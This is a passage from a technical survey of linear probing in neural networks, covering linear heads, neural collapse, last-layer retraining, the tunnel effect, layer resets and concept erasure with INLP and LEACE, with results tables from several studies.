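If a network with a linear head classifies 95 percent of inputs correctly, its head is a linear classifier with 95 percent accuracy on the last hidden representation. A well-trained linear probe for the same classes should do about as well there. The probe's success follows from the architecture and the network's accuracy, so it is not a discovery about how the network works. This argument does not extend to earlier layers, because nonlinear steps separate them from the head.

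Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make a broader claim. They argue that whatever a transformer extracts through a linear map must occupy a linear subspace that stays the same in every context, and that this explains why linear probes work. They assume that:

- each layer adds its output to the residual stream;
- the unembedding is a linear map, and so is the part of attention that carries content from one position to another;
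- the same parameters apply at every position;
- the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream.

Standard transformers largely satisfy these assumptions. The theorem applies to what Saurez and colleagues call communicable features. A feature f, such as whether a text refers to France, is communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and some fixed weighted sum of the logits recovers that value in every context c:

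φᵀ W_U h(c) = g(f(c))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, φ holds the weights of the sum, and g assigns a number to each value of the feature. The proof sets w_f = W_Uᵀφ, so the left-hand side becomes w_f·h(c). Two contexts with the same value of f must then have the same w_f·h(c), but their representations can differ in any direction perpendicular to w_f. The part of the representation that matters for f therefore lies along w_f, which depends on the feature and the model's weights but not on the context.

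The theorem's result depends largely on its definition of a communicable feature as one that a linear map can extract, so the theorem cannot show that any given concept has to take a linear form. The definition is also stricter than classification requires, since a head needs the correct logit to be the largest but does not need it to have the same value in every context. MLPs and the computation of attention weights also use the residual stream nonlinearly, and Saurez and colleagues accept that features passing through nonlinear gating may not follow the theorem.

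Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP head instead of the usual linear one. The MLP head reached about 95 percent accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 percent. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in those runs and no others. So when the head is nonlinear, the classes don't have to be linearly available at the layer before it. But an MLP normally ends in a linear map of its own, so the classes must still be linearly available at the MLP's hidden layer, which feeds that map.

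### Changing only the head of the XOR network

The two-unit XOR network shows what the head contributes. Its hidden layer computes h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), as derived in the previous section. Keep that layer fixed, use a cut-off of 0.5, and change only the head's weights:

| Input | (h_1, h_2) | h_1 − 2h_2 | h_1 − h_2 | h_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
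| (0,1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Function | | XOR | OR | AND |

Changing one weight in the head from −2 to −1 turns a network that computes XOR into one that computes OR. A linear head can compute XOR, OR or AND from the same hidden layer, depending on its weights. A linear probe for AND would score 100 percent on this hidden layer with any of the three heads, so a researcher can't tell from the probe's success which function the network computes.

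The hidden layer also limits which labellings the output head can produce. On the raw inputs, a linear head can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except XOR and its opposite. On the hidden layer it can produce those two, but only 8 labellings in total, because the layer merges (0,1) and (1,0). The head can no longer compute even a function as simple as "the first input is 1".

### Networks trained with a fixed head

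In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) found that learning the head's weights makes little difference for image classifiers. They gave each class a random weight vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and never updated these vectors. Training adjusted all the earlier layers as usual, but in the head it adjusted only the biases and a single number α that scaled all the logits together. They also rescaled each final representation to length 1.

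| Network and dataset | Accuracy with learned head | Accuracy with fixed head | Head's share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.03 | 93.14 | 0.07% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.73 | 77.67 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.3 | 75.3 | 8.01% |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.0 | 11.76% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9 | 65.4 | 52.56% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ShuffleNet is a compact network for devices with little memory, and more than half of its parameters are in the head. Keeping those parameters fixed lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. These are single comparisons, mostly with previously reported accuracies, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

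ResNet-50's learned head had an error of about 0.25, while Alain and Bengio's probe after the last block of a ResNet-50 had an error of 0.31. Both are linear classifiers on the same kind of averaged features. The two networks may differ in training and evaluation, but the gap suggests that the probe was somewhat worse than the best linear classifier for its layer. Some of the probes' error at earlier blocks may have the same cause.

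A fixed head worked less well for language. Hoffer and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next word on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words. They report poor results with random perpendicular vectors. With fixed vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives related words similar vectors, perplexity was 81.2, compared with 74.1 for a fully trained model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better. They suggest that perpendicular vectors did poorly because they make every pair of words equally unrelated. This is plausible, but they also fixed the word vectors at the network's input, so the experiment does not isolate the head's effect.

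Hoffer and colleagues showed that a network does not need to learn the class directions in its output head, provided its other layers can adapt to them. A fixed head works for images because the earlier layers learn to move each class towards the direction that the head happens to have for it. Once training is over, the network depends on those directions, and shuffling the weight vectors among the classes would produce wrong answers on nearly every image.

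### Neural collapse

Even a trainable head tends towards a predictable arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers with three types of architecture on seven datasets, each with the same number of training images per class. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, and in this late phase they observed four trends, which they call neural collapse. Let μ_c be the mean of the last-layer representations of the training images in class c, μ_G the mean over all classes, and C the number of classes.

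- **NC1, variability collapse.** The representations of each class gather at their class mean, so the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training images approaches zero.
- **NC2, convergence to a simplex.** The centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths and equal angles, and are as far apart as those conditions allow. The cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1). Three classes end up 120 degrees apart in a plane, and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The full name of this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
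- **NC3, self-duality.** Each class's weight vector w_c in the head lines up with the centred mean of that class, up to a scale factor common to all classes.
- **NC4, nearest class mean.** The head's choice, the class with the largest w_c·h + b_c, approaches the class with the smallest distance ‖h − μ_c‖.

NC4 follows from the two properties before it if the biases favour no class. Take the global mean as the origin and expand the squared distance:

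‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μ_c·h + ‖μ_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 the last term is too. The class with the nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest μ_c·h. Under NC3, that class also has the largest w_c·h.

After full collapse, a researcher could delete the head and reconstruct it, up to scale, from the class means of the last layer's training activations. This also helps explain why Hoffer and colleagues lost so little accuracy with a fixed head. When there are at least as many features as classes, their head's weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, so subtracting the average weight vector from each one produces a simplex. The subtraction changes all the logits by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Their fixed head was therefore equivalent to the arrangement that a learned head approaches.

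Later researchers fixed the head as a simplex. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) reviews this work, including a demonstration that such a head can induce neural collapse even when some classes have far more examples than others. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) places a fixed simplex head beside a learned one to adjust the model's confidence.

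Early proofs ignored the layers before the head and treated each training example's final representation as a set of numbers that the optimiser could choose freely. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) notes that, with this simplification, the simplex is the unique optimum for several loss functions. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove a similar result for whole networks, assuming balanced classes, a penalty on large weights, and layer normalisation. They show that in deep enough networks, every set of weights with the lowest possible loss gives approximately collapsed representations, and that the approximation improves with depth. They do not prove that training finds such weights.

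Other findings suggest that neural collapse only partly describes networks in use. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that representations of test images do not collapse the way those of training images do, and that in several settings more collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for NC1 in ResNet-50 and BERT models that they fine-tuned on four benchmarks for the usual number of epochs (passes through the training data), and it did not seem to occur even on the training data. For such models, a head built from the class means may differ substantially from the learned one.

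### Retraining only the head

In the studies of fixed heads, the other layers could adapt to the head. If a researcher instead freezes those layers and trains a new head, the head's weights can make a large difference, particularly when the training data were unbalanced.

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 training images per class. They trained a ResNeXt-50 network in the ordinary way. Then they froze everything before the head, gave the head new random weights, and trained it for 10 epochs on a sample in which every class was equally common. The classes were also equally common in the test set.

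| Training | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| New head, other layers frozen | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| All layers fine-tuned at a low learning rate | 61.9 | 45.6 | 22.8 | 48.8 |

Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 7.7 to 27.0 percent without any change to the representations. The features that distinguish these classes were already largely linearly available, but the original head used them poorly. Fine-tuning the other layers as well gave slightly worse results overall.

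Kang and colleagues found that the original head had longer weight vectors for the more common classes. A longer vector enlarges a class's region and shrinks its neighbours' regions, as in the cat and dog example. They fixed most of this without any training by dividing each weight vector by a power of its own length, w_c / ‖w_c‖^τ, with τ between 0 and 1. This raised overall accuracy to 49.4 percent. Replacing the head with a rule that picks the nearest class mean gave 47.3 percent, also better than the original head.

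A head can also give too much weight to a feature that predicts the class only in the training data. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of landscapes, 95 percent of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Ordinary networks do badly on the exceptions. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced the backgrounds with plain grey to test whether such a network had learned anything about the birds. Its accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 93.7 percent. Another network, trained on images with no exceptions, was 38.4 percent accurate on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94 percent accurate on the worse class when the backgrounds were grey.

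They then discarded the head and trained a new one on a small held-out set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They repeated this on three other datasets. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group it did worst on, including results for Group DRO, a method that uses group labels to train the entire network.

| Dataset | Misleading feature | Original head | New head | Group DRO |
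|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Training only a new head did about as well as training every layer with group labels, except on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell, for instance from 98.1 to 94.2 percent on Waterbirds, because the background is a useful clue for most images. The networks started from models pretrained on other data, which may already have had the relevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results without pretraining on other datasets.

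Hill and colleagues tested why retraining the head helps. Their evidence pointed to the balance of the groups in the held-out data, rather than to their initial hypothesis that retraining counteracts neural collapse. A new head was no better than the original when the held-out data had the same balance as the training data, but accuracy on the worst group rose sharply when the balance was better. This supports the view that the head selects among available functions. The last layer makes both the bird and the background linearly available, and the data used to train the head determine how much weight each gets.

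The frozen layers limit what a new head can achieve. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the two always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit. A new head could still classify the harder object accurately if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or a truck. On ImageNet, they retrained ResNet-50's head on images with altered textures. This raised the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that the network classified by shape from 21.4 to 34.0 percent. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4 percent, so the new head achieved about a fifth of that gain.

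Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found a similar limit in photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, coloured patches appeared next to many benign lesions but never next to malignant ones. A new head raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3 to 77.7 percent. Some features the new head relied on responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A head cannot separate these two responses, because it can only scale the feature as a whole. Le and colleagues identified these features by inspecting activation maps for example images, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error they explain. If they are common, fixing the error requires retraining the layers that compute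 them.

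## How class separation grows with depth, and what the later layers add

The frozen layers limit how well a new head can perform. In ResNet-50, probe accuracy rises up to the last block. In many other networks it levels off much earlier, sometimes a third of the way in. The remaining layers hardly change probe accuracy, but resetting them to untrained weights can still make a network fail badly.

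### Marking the depth at which classes separate

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached linear probes throughout an MLP (here a plain stack of fully connected layers), VGG-19 (a convolutional network without skip connections) and ResNet-34, all trained to classify images. They looked for the first layer at which a probe reaches 95 or 98 percent of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. One of their datasets, CINIC-10, has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but more images.

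| Network | Dataset | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The choice of threshold can greatly change where the tunnel starts. For a network with a final accuracy of 90 percent, the two thresholds are only 2.7 percentage points apart, yet using the stricter one moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. The boundary there is blurred, unlike the sharp boundary in VGG-19.

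In MLPs with 6 to 12 layers, the tunnel always began at about the fourth layer, so extra depth only lengthened it. Training on fewer classes also lengthened the tunnel. A ResNet-34 reached the 95 percent mark at layer 9 when trained on three of CINIC-10's classes, and at layer 17 when trained on all ten. ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, fits this pattern. Its probes were 59 percent accurate after block 14 and 69 percent accurate after block 16, so by the 95 percent rule a tunnel could not begin before block 15. Long tunnels seem to occur in networks with many more layers than their task requires, so a trained network will not necessarily have one.

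Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, mark the depth with a simpler classifier. At each layer i they compute the mean representation μ_(i,c) of the training examples in each class c. They then assign every training example x to the class with the nearest mean:

ĥ_i(x) = argmin_c ‖f_i(x) − μ_(i,c)‖

Here f_i(x) is the representation of x at layer i. The ε-effective depth is the lowest layer at which this rule's error on the training data is at most ε. If no layer qualifies, it is the total number of layers. Galanti and colleagues propose that every dataset has a depth L_0, and that all networks with at least L_0 layers separate the classes in this way from about layer L_0 onwards. They studied MLPs and convolutional networks whose layers all have the same size. The constant boundary in Masarczyk and colleagues'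 MLPs independently supports the idea, although it comes from a different measure.

Both of these measures describe a network's average behaviour on a dataset. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, instead assign a depth to each input. At a series of layers from the raw input to the final softmax, they find the 30 training examples whose representations are closest to the input's and take the most common class among them as that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this prediction matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. If the predictions at layers 0 to 5 are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the network answers "cat", the prediction depth is 3, because the prediction at layer 2 is "dog".

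The definition of prediction depth doesn't use the true label, so wrong answers have a prediction depth too. In a ResNet-18, typical images of a class often had a depth of 0, while the predictions for mislabelled or confusing images kept changing until the softmax. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 such networks on different random subsets of the data. Answers with a low prediction depth were more often correct, and the networks agreed on them more often.

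### Why the measures can disagree

The nearest-mean rule is linear, since it picks the class with the largest μ_c·h − ‖μ_c‖²/2. If it separates a dataset perfectly, some linear probe does too, but the converse is false. Suppose a layer outputs a single number, with class A at 1, 2 and 9 and class B at 10, 11 and 12. A linear probe with a cut-off at 9.5 classifies all six correctly. The class means are 4 and 11, so the nearest-mean rule puts the cut-off at 7.5 and misclassifies the 9. On the same data, the nearest-mean rule can't reach a given error at an earlier layer than the best linear classifier does.

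A vote among neighbours can separate classes that no linear probe can. With enough examples near each of the four XOR inputs, for instance, it would classify all four correctly. Prediction depth can therefore come earlier than linear separability, but it can also come later, because a single change of vote in a late layer raises the prediction depth.

Measurements of class separation also depend on whether they use training data or new data. Galanti and colleagues measure training error, which a network can reduce by memorising labels that have no connection to the inputs. They found that effective depth rises with the share of random labels in the training data, so it partly reflects how much the network has had to memorise. Memorising those labels would not raise a linear probe's accuracy on new images.

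A flat depth profile can also hide changes in how individual inputs are classified. If the probes at layers 8 and 9 each classify 90 of 100 images correctly but have no errors in common, 20 images have changed between right and wrong. Baldock and colleagues found a group of CIFAR-10 images, including some of ostriches, that later layers classified much less accurately than early ones. Among the 100 most extreme cases, the neighbours' vote at layer 4 was right 98 percent of the time and the full ResNet-18 only 25 percent. The early layers tended to put the images in this group near their true class, and later layers moved them towards another.

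This result shows that a class can be available in an early layer even when the network outputs a different one. It does not show that layer 4 is the better classifier in general, because the images were selected for having low depth when they were in the training set, with their labels, and high depth when they were not. That selection favours images that an early layer classifies correctly and the finished network gets wrong, and it requires knowing each image's label, so it could not be applied to new, unlabelled images.

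The depth at which classes separate also depends on how the network was trained. Baldock and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy training with a loss whose gradient is zero once the correct class's logit is at least as large as the others. The average gap between the two largest logits was 16 in the cross-entropy network and about 0.0002 in the other, which clustered its training images accurately by class only in the very last layers. The two networks also differed in optimiser and learning rate, so the loss may not be the only cause of the late clustering, but the result still shows that classification does not always require early clustering.

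### What changes after the probe curve flattens

Accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each input falls, but the arrangement of the representations keeps changing in the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues measured each layer's numerical rank, roughly the number of directions in which its representations vary appreciably, by counting the singular values of their covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In the MLP and VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell steeply through the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. One would expect this if each class shrinks towards a single point, since ten points span at most nine dimensions around their common mean. The rank stayed higher in ResNet-34 and briefly jumped at layer 29, the end of a group of blocks.

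In VGG-19, the examples of each class moved closer together through the tunnel while the class means moved further apart. The same tendencies occur in the last layer late in training as part of neural collapse, so the network appears to produce them gradually through the tunnel. The nearest-mean separability that Galanti and colleagues found in intermediate layers is a weak form of the fourth property of neural collapse. Neither result shows that the full simplex arrangement appears in intermediate layers.

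Cross-entropy probably explains the continued change. After a training image is classified correctly, its loss still falls as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, and tight clusters that are far apart make large gaps possible. A layer can therefore lower the loss considerably without making any more images linearly separable.

Clusters can also form much later than a probe's accuracy would suggest. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for peaks in the density of representations without using class labels. In ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, the representations formed a single peak at layer 34. By layer 97 there was one peak for animals and one for objects, and peaks for individual classes emerged only around layer 140. Most of the change took place in a few layers near the output, whereas the accuracy of Alain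 and Bengio's probes on the shallower ResNet-50 improved much more gradually. The results are compatible because a linear boundary can separate classes within a cloud of points that has no gap, while separate peaks require a denser region on each side of the boundary. Doimo found that peaks formed more gradually in a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, and appeared from the middle of the network onward.

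A direct way to compare layers with equally accurate probes is to see how much noise each probe can tolerate. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, did this with language models. He trained a probe f_ℓ at each layer ℓ to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". He then added random noise to the activations h_ℓ and recorded the smallest noise level at which accuracy dropped below 60 percent:

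σ*_ℓ = min{σ : A(f_ℓ, h_ℓ + ε) < 0.6}, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

A is the probe's accuracy on test sentences, and σ takes a few fixed values, such as 1, 3 and 10. In OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, average probe accuracy was about 94 percent after 4,000 training steps and hardly changed afterwards. At step 36,000, the late layers tolerated an average noise level of 10.0, the middle layers 3.0 and the early layers 1.4.

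Most of this difference came from scale. If a layer's activations are ten times larger but otherwise the same, a probe on them can tolerate ten times as much noise. Activations in OLMo-2 grow about eightfold from early to late layers. After Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this, the ratio of late-layer to early-layer noise tolerance fell from about 7–15 to about 2. The later layers still seem to hold the distinction more robustly. The result concerns one property in a small language model, so it is only suggestive for image classifiers.

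### Worse transfer to other data

Pulling a class towards a single point makes classification easier for the head, but it discards differences that may matter for another task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of their experiments, probe accuracy on the new classes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel. Accuracy fell through the tunnel roughly in step with the rank of the representations. In a further comparison of several datasets, accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

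They measured the tunnel's harm more directly by splitting CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and training VGG-19 on one after the other. Training on the second task reduced accuracy on the first from 92.0 to 50.8 percent. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the first task's original data. This raised accuracy to 56.1 percent when the classifier was placed after the tunnel and to 74.4 percent when it was placed directly on the extractor. Much more information about the old classes was therefore linearly available before the tunnel than after it.

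These networks were small classifiers of small images. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. When they fine-tuned the model on a dataset, probes for that dataset did best at the end of the network. When they left the pretrained weights frozen, probes of the last layers often did worse than probes of the middle ones, especially on images unlike the pretraining data, such as those with added noise. They could not measure this difference from the pretraining data directly, so they ranked datasets by the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, which also depends on how hard each dataset is.

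Skean and colleagues concluded that the final layer is best in vision transformers and that intermediate layers help mainly in models trained to predict the next piece of an input. Odonnat and colleagues point out that this earlier study tested its vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' pretraining data. This convincingly explains the conflict between the two studies, since either the final layer or an intermediate layer can be best in the same transformer, depending on the test data.

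The best place for a probe can also be inside a transformer block. In this model, the MLP in each block widens the representation fourfold, then its second linear map narrows it again. The table gives the accuracy of probes before and after that second map and at the block's output, each at its best layer.

| Dataset | After the activation function | After the second linear map | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
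| CIFAR-10 | 85.30 | 89.98 | 92.07 |
| Flowers | 91.64 | 95.23 | 96.62 |
| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 71.15 | 60.90 | 67.75 |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 63.35 | 58.00 | 59.80 |
| Sketches | 34.90 | 28.45 | 32.99 |

Under strong shift, probes on the wide activations were the most accurate, and accuracy fell by up to ten points after the linear map narrowed them. In the first two rows, accuracy rose across the map. A linear map can lower the best possible linear accuracy but not raise it, so the probes on the wide activations in those rows must have fallen short of the best linear classifier, perhaps because they had four times as many weights and overfitted. Differences of a few points between sites of different width are therefore weak evidence about the representations themselves.

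In a much larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained over 144,000 probes and found the same site useful in other models. The vision part covered 18 datasets and 15 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The wide activation inside the MLP was the best type of site in 64.8 percent of the 270 model-dataset pairs, and the block output was best in 5.9 percent. The best layer varied but was most often the last, whereas in the earlier study this site did badly in the last layers under distribution shift. The two studies used different models and combined the image patches differently, so the finding about the site may be more reliable than the finding about the exact layer.

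The gain over the usual probe on the last block's output depended on the data. For the 307-million-parameter version of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, the best site added 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of rough drawings. The gain tended to be larger on datasets that were harder for all the models, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best site by its test accuracy, which inflates the gain somewhat. Always using the activation in the last layer avoids this problem, and doing so improved accuracy in 63.7 percent of combinations. In language models, a fixed site about 60 percent of the way through the network gave on average 86 percent of the best site's gain. Probing only block outputs can therefore miss the site where a linear probe classifies best.

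### Resetting the later layers

Measured by the probe, the tunnel adds almost nothing for the classes the network was trained on. Masarczyk and colleagues also found that in VGG-19 the tunnel's weights changed much less during training than the extractor's. Even so, when they reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values and left the rest of the network unchanged, performance "deteriorated significantly", although they give no figure.

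This is strong evidence that the later layers of a trained network are not idle. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that the tunnel's small weight changes matter a great deal to the network's performance. They note that the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first few dozen training steps, so a small change in the weights may be enough to reorganise the representations. Their statement elsewhere that the tunnel compresses representations without contributing to performance is true of probe accuracy, but not of the network's own output, which depends on the tunnel's trained weights.

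The idea for the reset came from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019), which mostly reset one layer at a time. In a small fully connected network for MNIST, resetting the first layer to its initial weights destroyed accuracy, but resetting any other single layer had little effect. In VGG networks, the layers near the input were again the sensitive ones. In ResNets, the sensitive blocks were spread through the network, typically at the start of each group of blocks.

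These results seem to contradict the tunnel reset because the experiments reset different numbers of layers at once. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the layers after the first in a deeper MNIST network, accuracy fell sharply, even though each of those layers had tolerated a reset on its own. Resetting every other layer did much less damage. The remaining trained layers may be able to correct the distortion from one reset layer, but resetting several in a row leaves no trained layers to correct it. Finding no effect from resetting single layers therefore does not show that the whole group is dispensable.

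In the small MNIST network, giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance, although resetting most layers to their own initial weights had done little harm. During training, the neighbouring layers had adapted to those particular initial weights. A successful reset to the initial weights therefore shows that training didn't need to change that layer much, not that the layer's output is irrelevant.

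Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets with most blocks frozen at their initial weights, and others with those blocks removed before training. The table gives test errors in percent. The third column is the average error from resetting one block at a time, while the last two columns are for networks in which every block except the first in each group was frozen or removed.

| Network and dataset | Normal training | One block reset afterwards | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
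|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when most of its blocks were left untrained. Accuracy fell far more when Zhang and colleagues reset groups of blocks after normal training, because the other layers could no longer adapt. On ImageNet, removing the blocks lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by almost ten points, so extra depth helps more on a harder task.

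Masarczyk and colleagues similarly found that VGG networks trained from scratch without the extra layers did about as well as the original, provided they were at least as long as its extractor. A network does not need a tunnel to classify CIFAR-10, but one trained with a tunnel comes to depend on it. In their two-task experiment, they also swapped the tunnels from before and after training on the second task. Accuracy on the first task was 92.0 percent with the original tunnel and 92.5 percent with the later one. They take this to mean that the tunnel is not specific to a task, but the later tunnel was the original one after further training and may have changed very little. When the two tasks had different numbers of classes, a tunnel from the task with fewer classes worked poorly on the other task.

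The tunnel reset does not show how the damage arises. Untrained layers can reduce linear separation, as Alain and Bengio's stack of 32 random layers showed, so the reset tunnel may have destroyed the separation that the extractor had built. Or it may have preserved much of the separation, but in directions that do not match the head's weights. A new linear probe trained on the reset tunnel's output would distinguish the two cases, since it would fail in the first and do well in the second.

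## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Resetting VGG-19's tunnel showed that the network depends on its later layers, but the reset disturbed everything those layers compute. To test whether a network uses a particular concept, researchers have to change that concept in a representation, leave the rest alone as far as possible, and check whether the output changes. They either remove the concept or replace its value with the one from another input.

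### Removing a probe's direction

A linear probe for a two-class concept can score inputs with a single weight vector. Let w be that vector, scaled to length 1. The simplest removal subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h' = h − (h·w)w

Suppose a layer's activation is h = (2, 1) and the probe's weight vector is w = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·w = 2, and subtracting 2w from h gives h' = (0.8, −0.6), for which h'·w = 0. Removing the component along w from every input's activation in this way means the probe gives every input the same score. The researcher runs the remaining layers on h' and compares the result with the network's normal output.

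Other directions may still carry the concept, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeat the removal with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project out every direction that the classifier's weights use.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common class.

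They applied this to BERT's last layer, just before the head that predicts words. They masked no words in the main experiment, so BERT's normal accuracy was about 94 percent. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
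| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that removing information about where phrases start did not lower BERT's accuracy, even though a probe detects it well. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. They conclude that dependency information matters too, but their evidence for this is weak. Erasing it required removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, which leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much.

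Removing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back as extra features and fine-tuned the word-prediction head. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech, but only to 73.8 percent for dependencies.

They also removed properties from earlier layers and found that BERT could often rebuild them. When they removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later nonlinear layers can reconstruct the property from what remains. Probe accuracy by layer was a poor guide to where BERT used part of speech. Removal from layer 11 did the most damage, 41 points, although probes were over 80 percent accurate at every layer. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its training task, removal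 mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

### Erasing a concept by equalising the class means

INLP often removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest sufficient removal from the theorem that a constant guess can match the cross-entropy of the best linear predictor if and only if every class has the same mean representation.

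One half of the proof starts from the fact that, for any linear predictor and any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, replacing every example with its class mean cannot raise the average loss. If all the class means coincide, this replacement makes the examples indistinguishable, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess.

To erase a concept linearly, it is therefore enough to make the class means equal. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, does this with the smallest average squared change that any linear map plus a constant can achieve:

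r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h])

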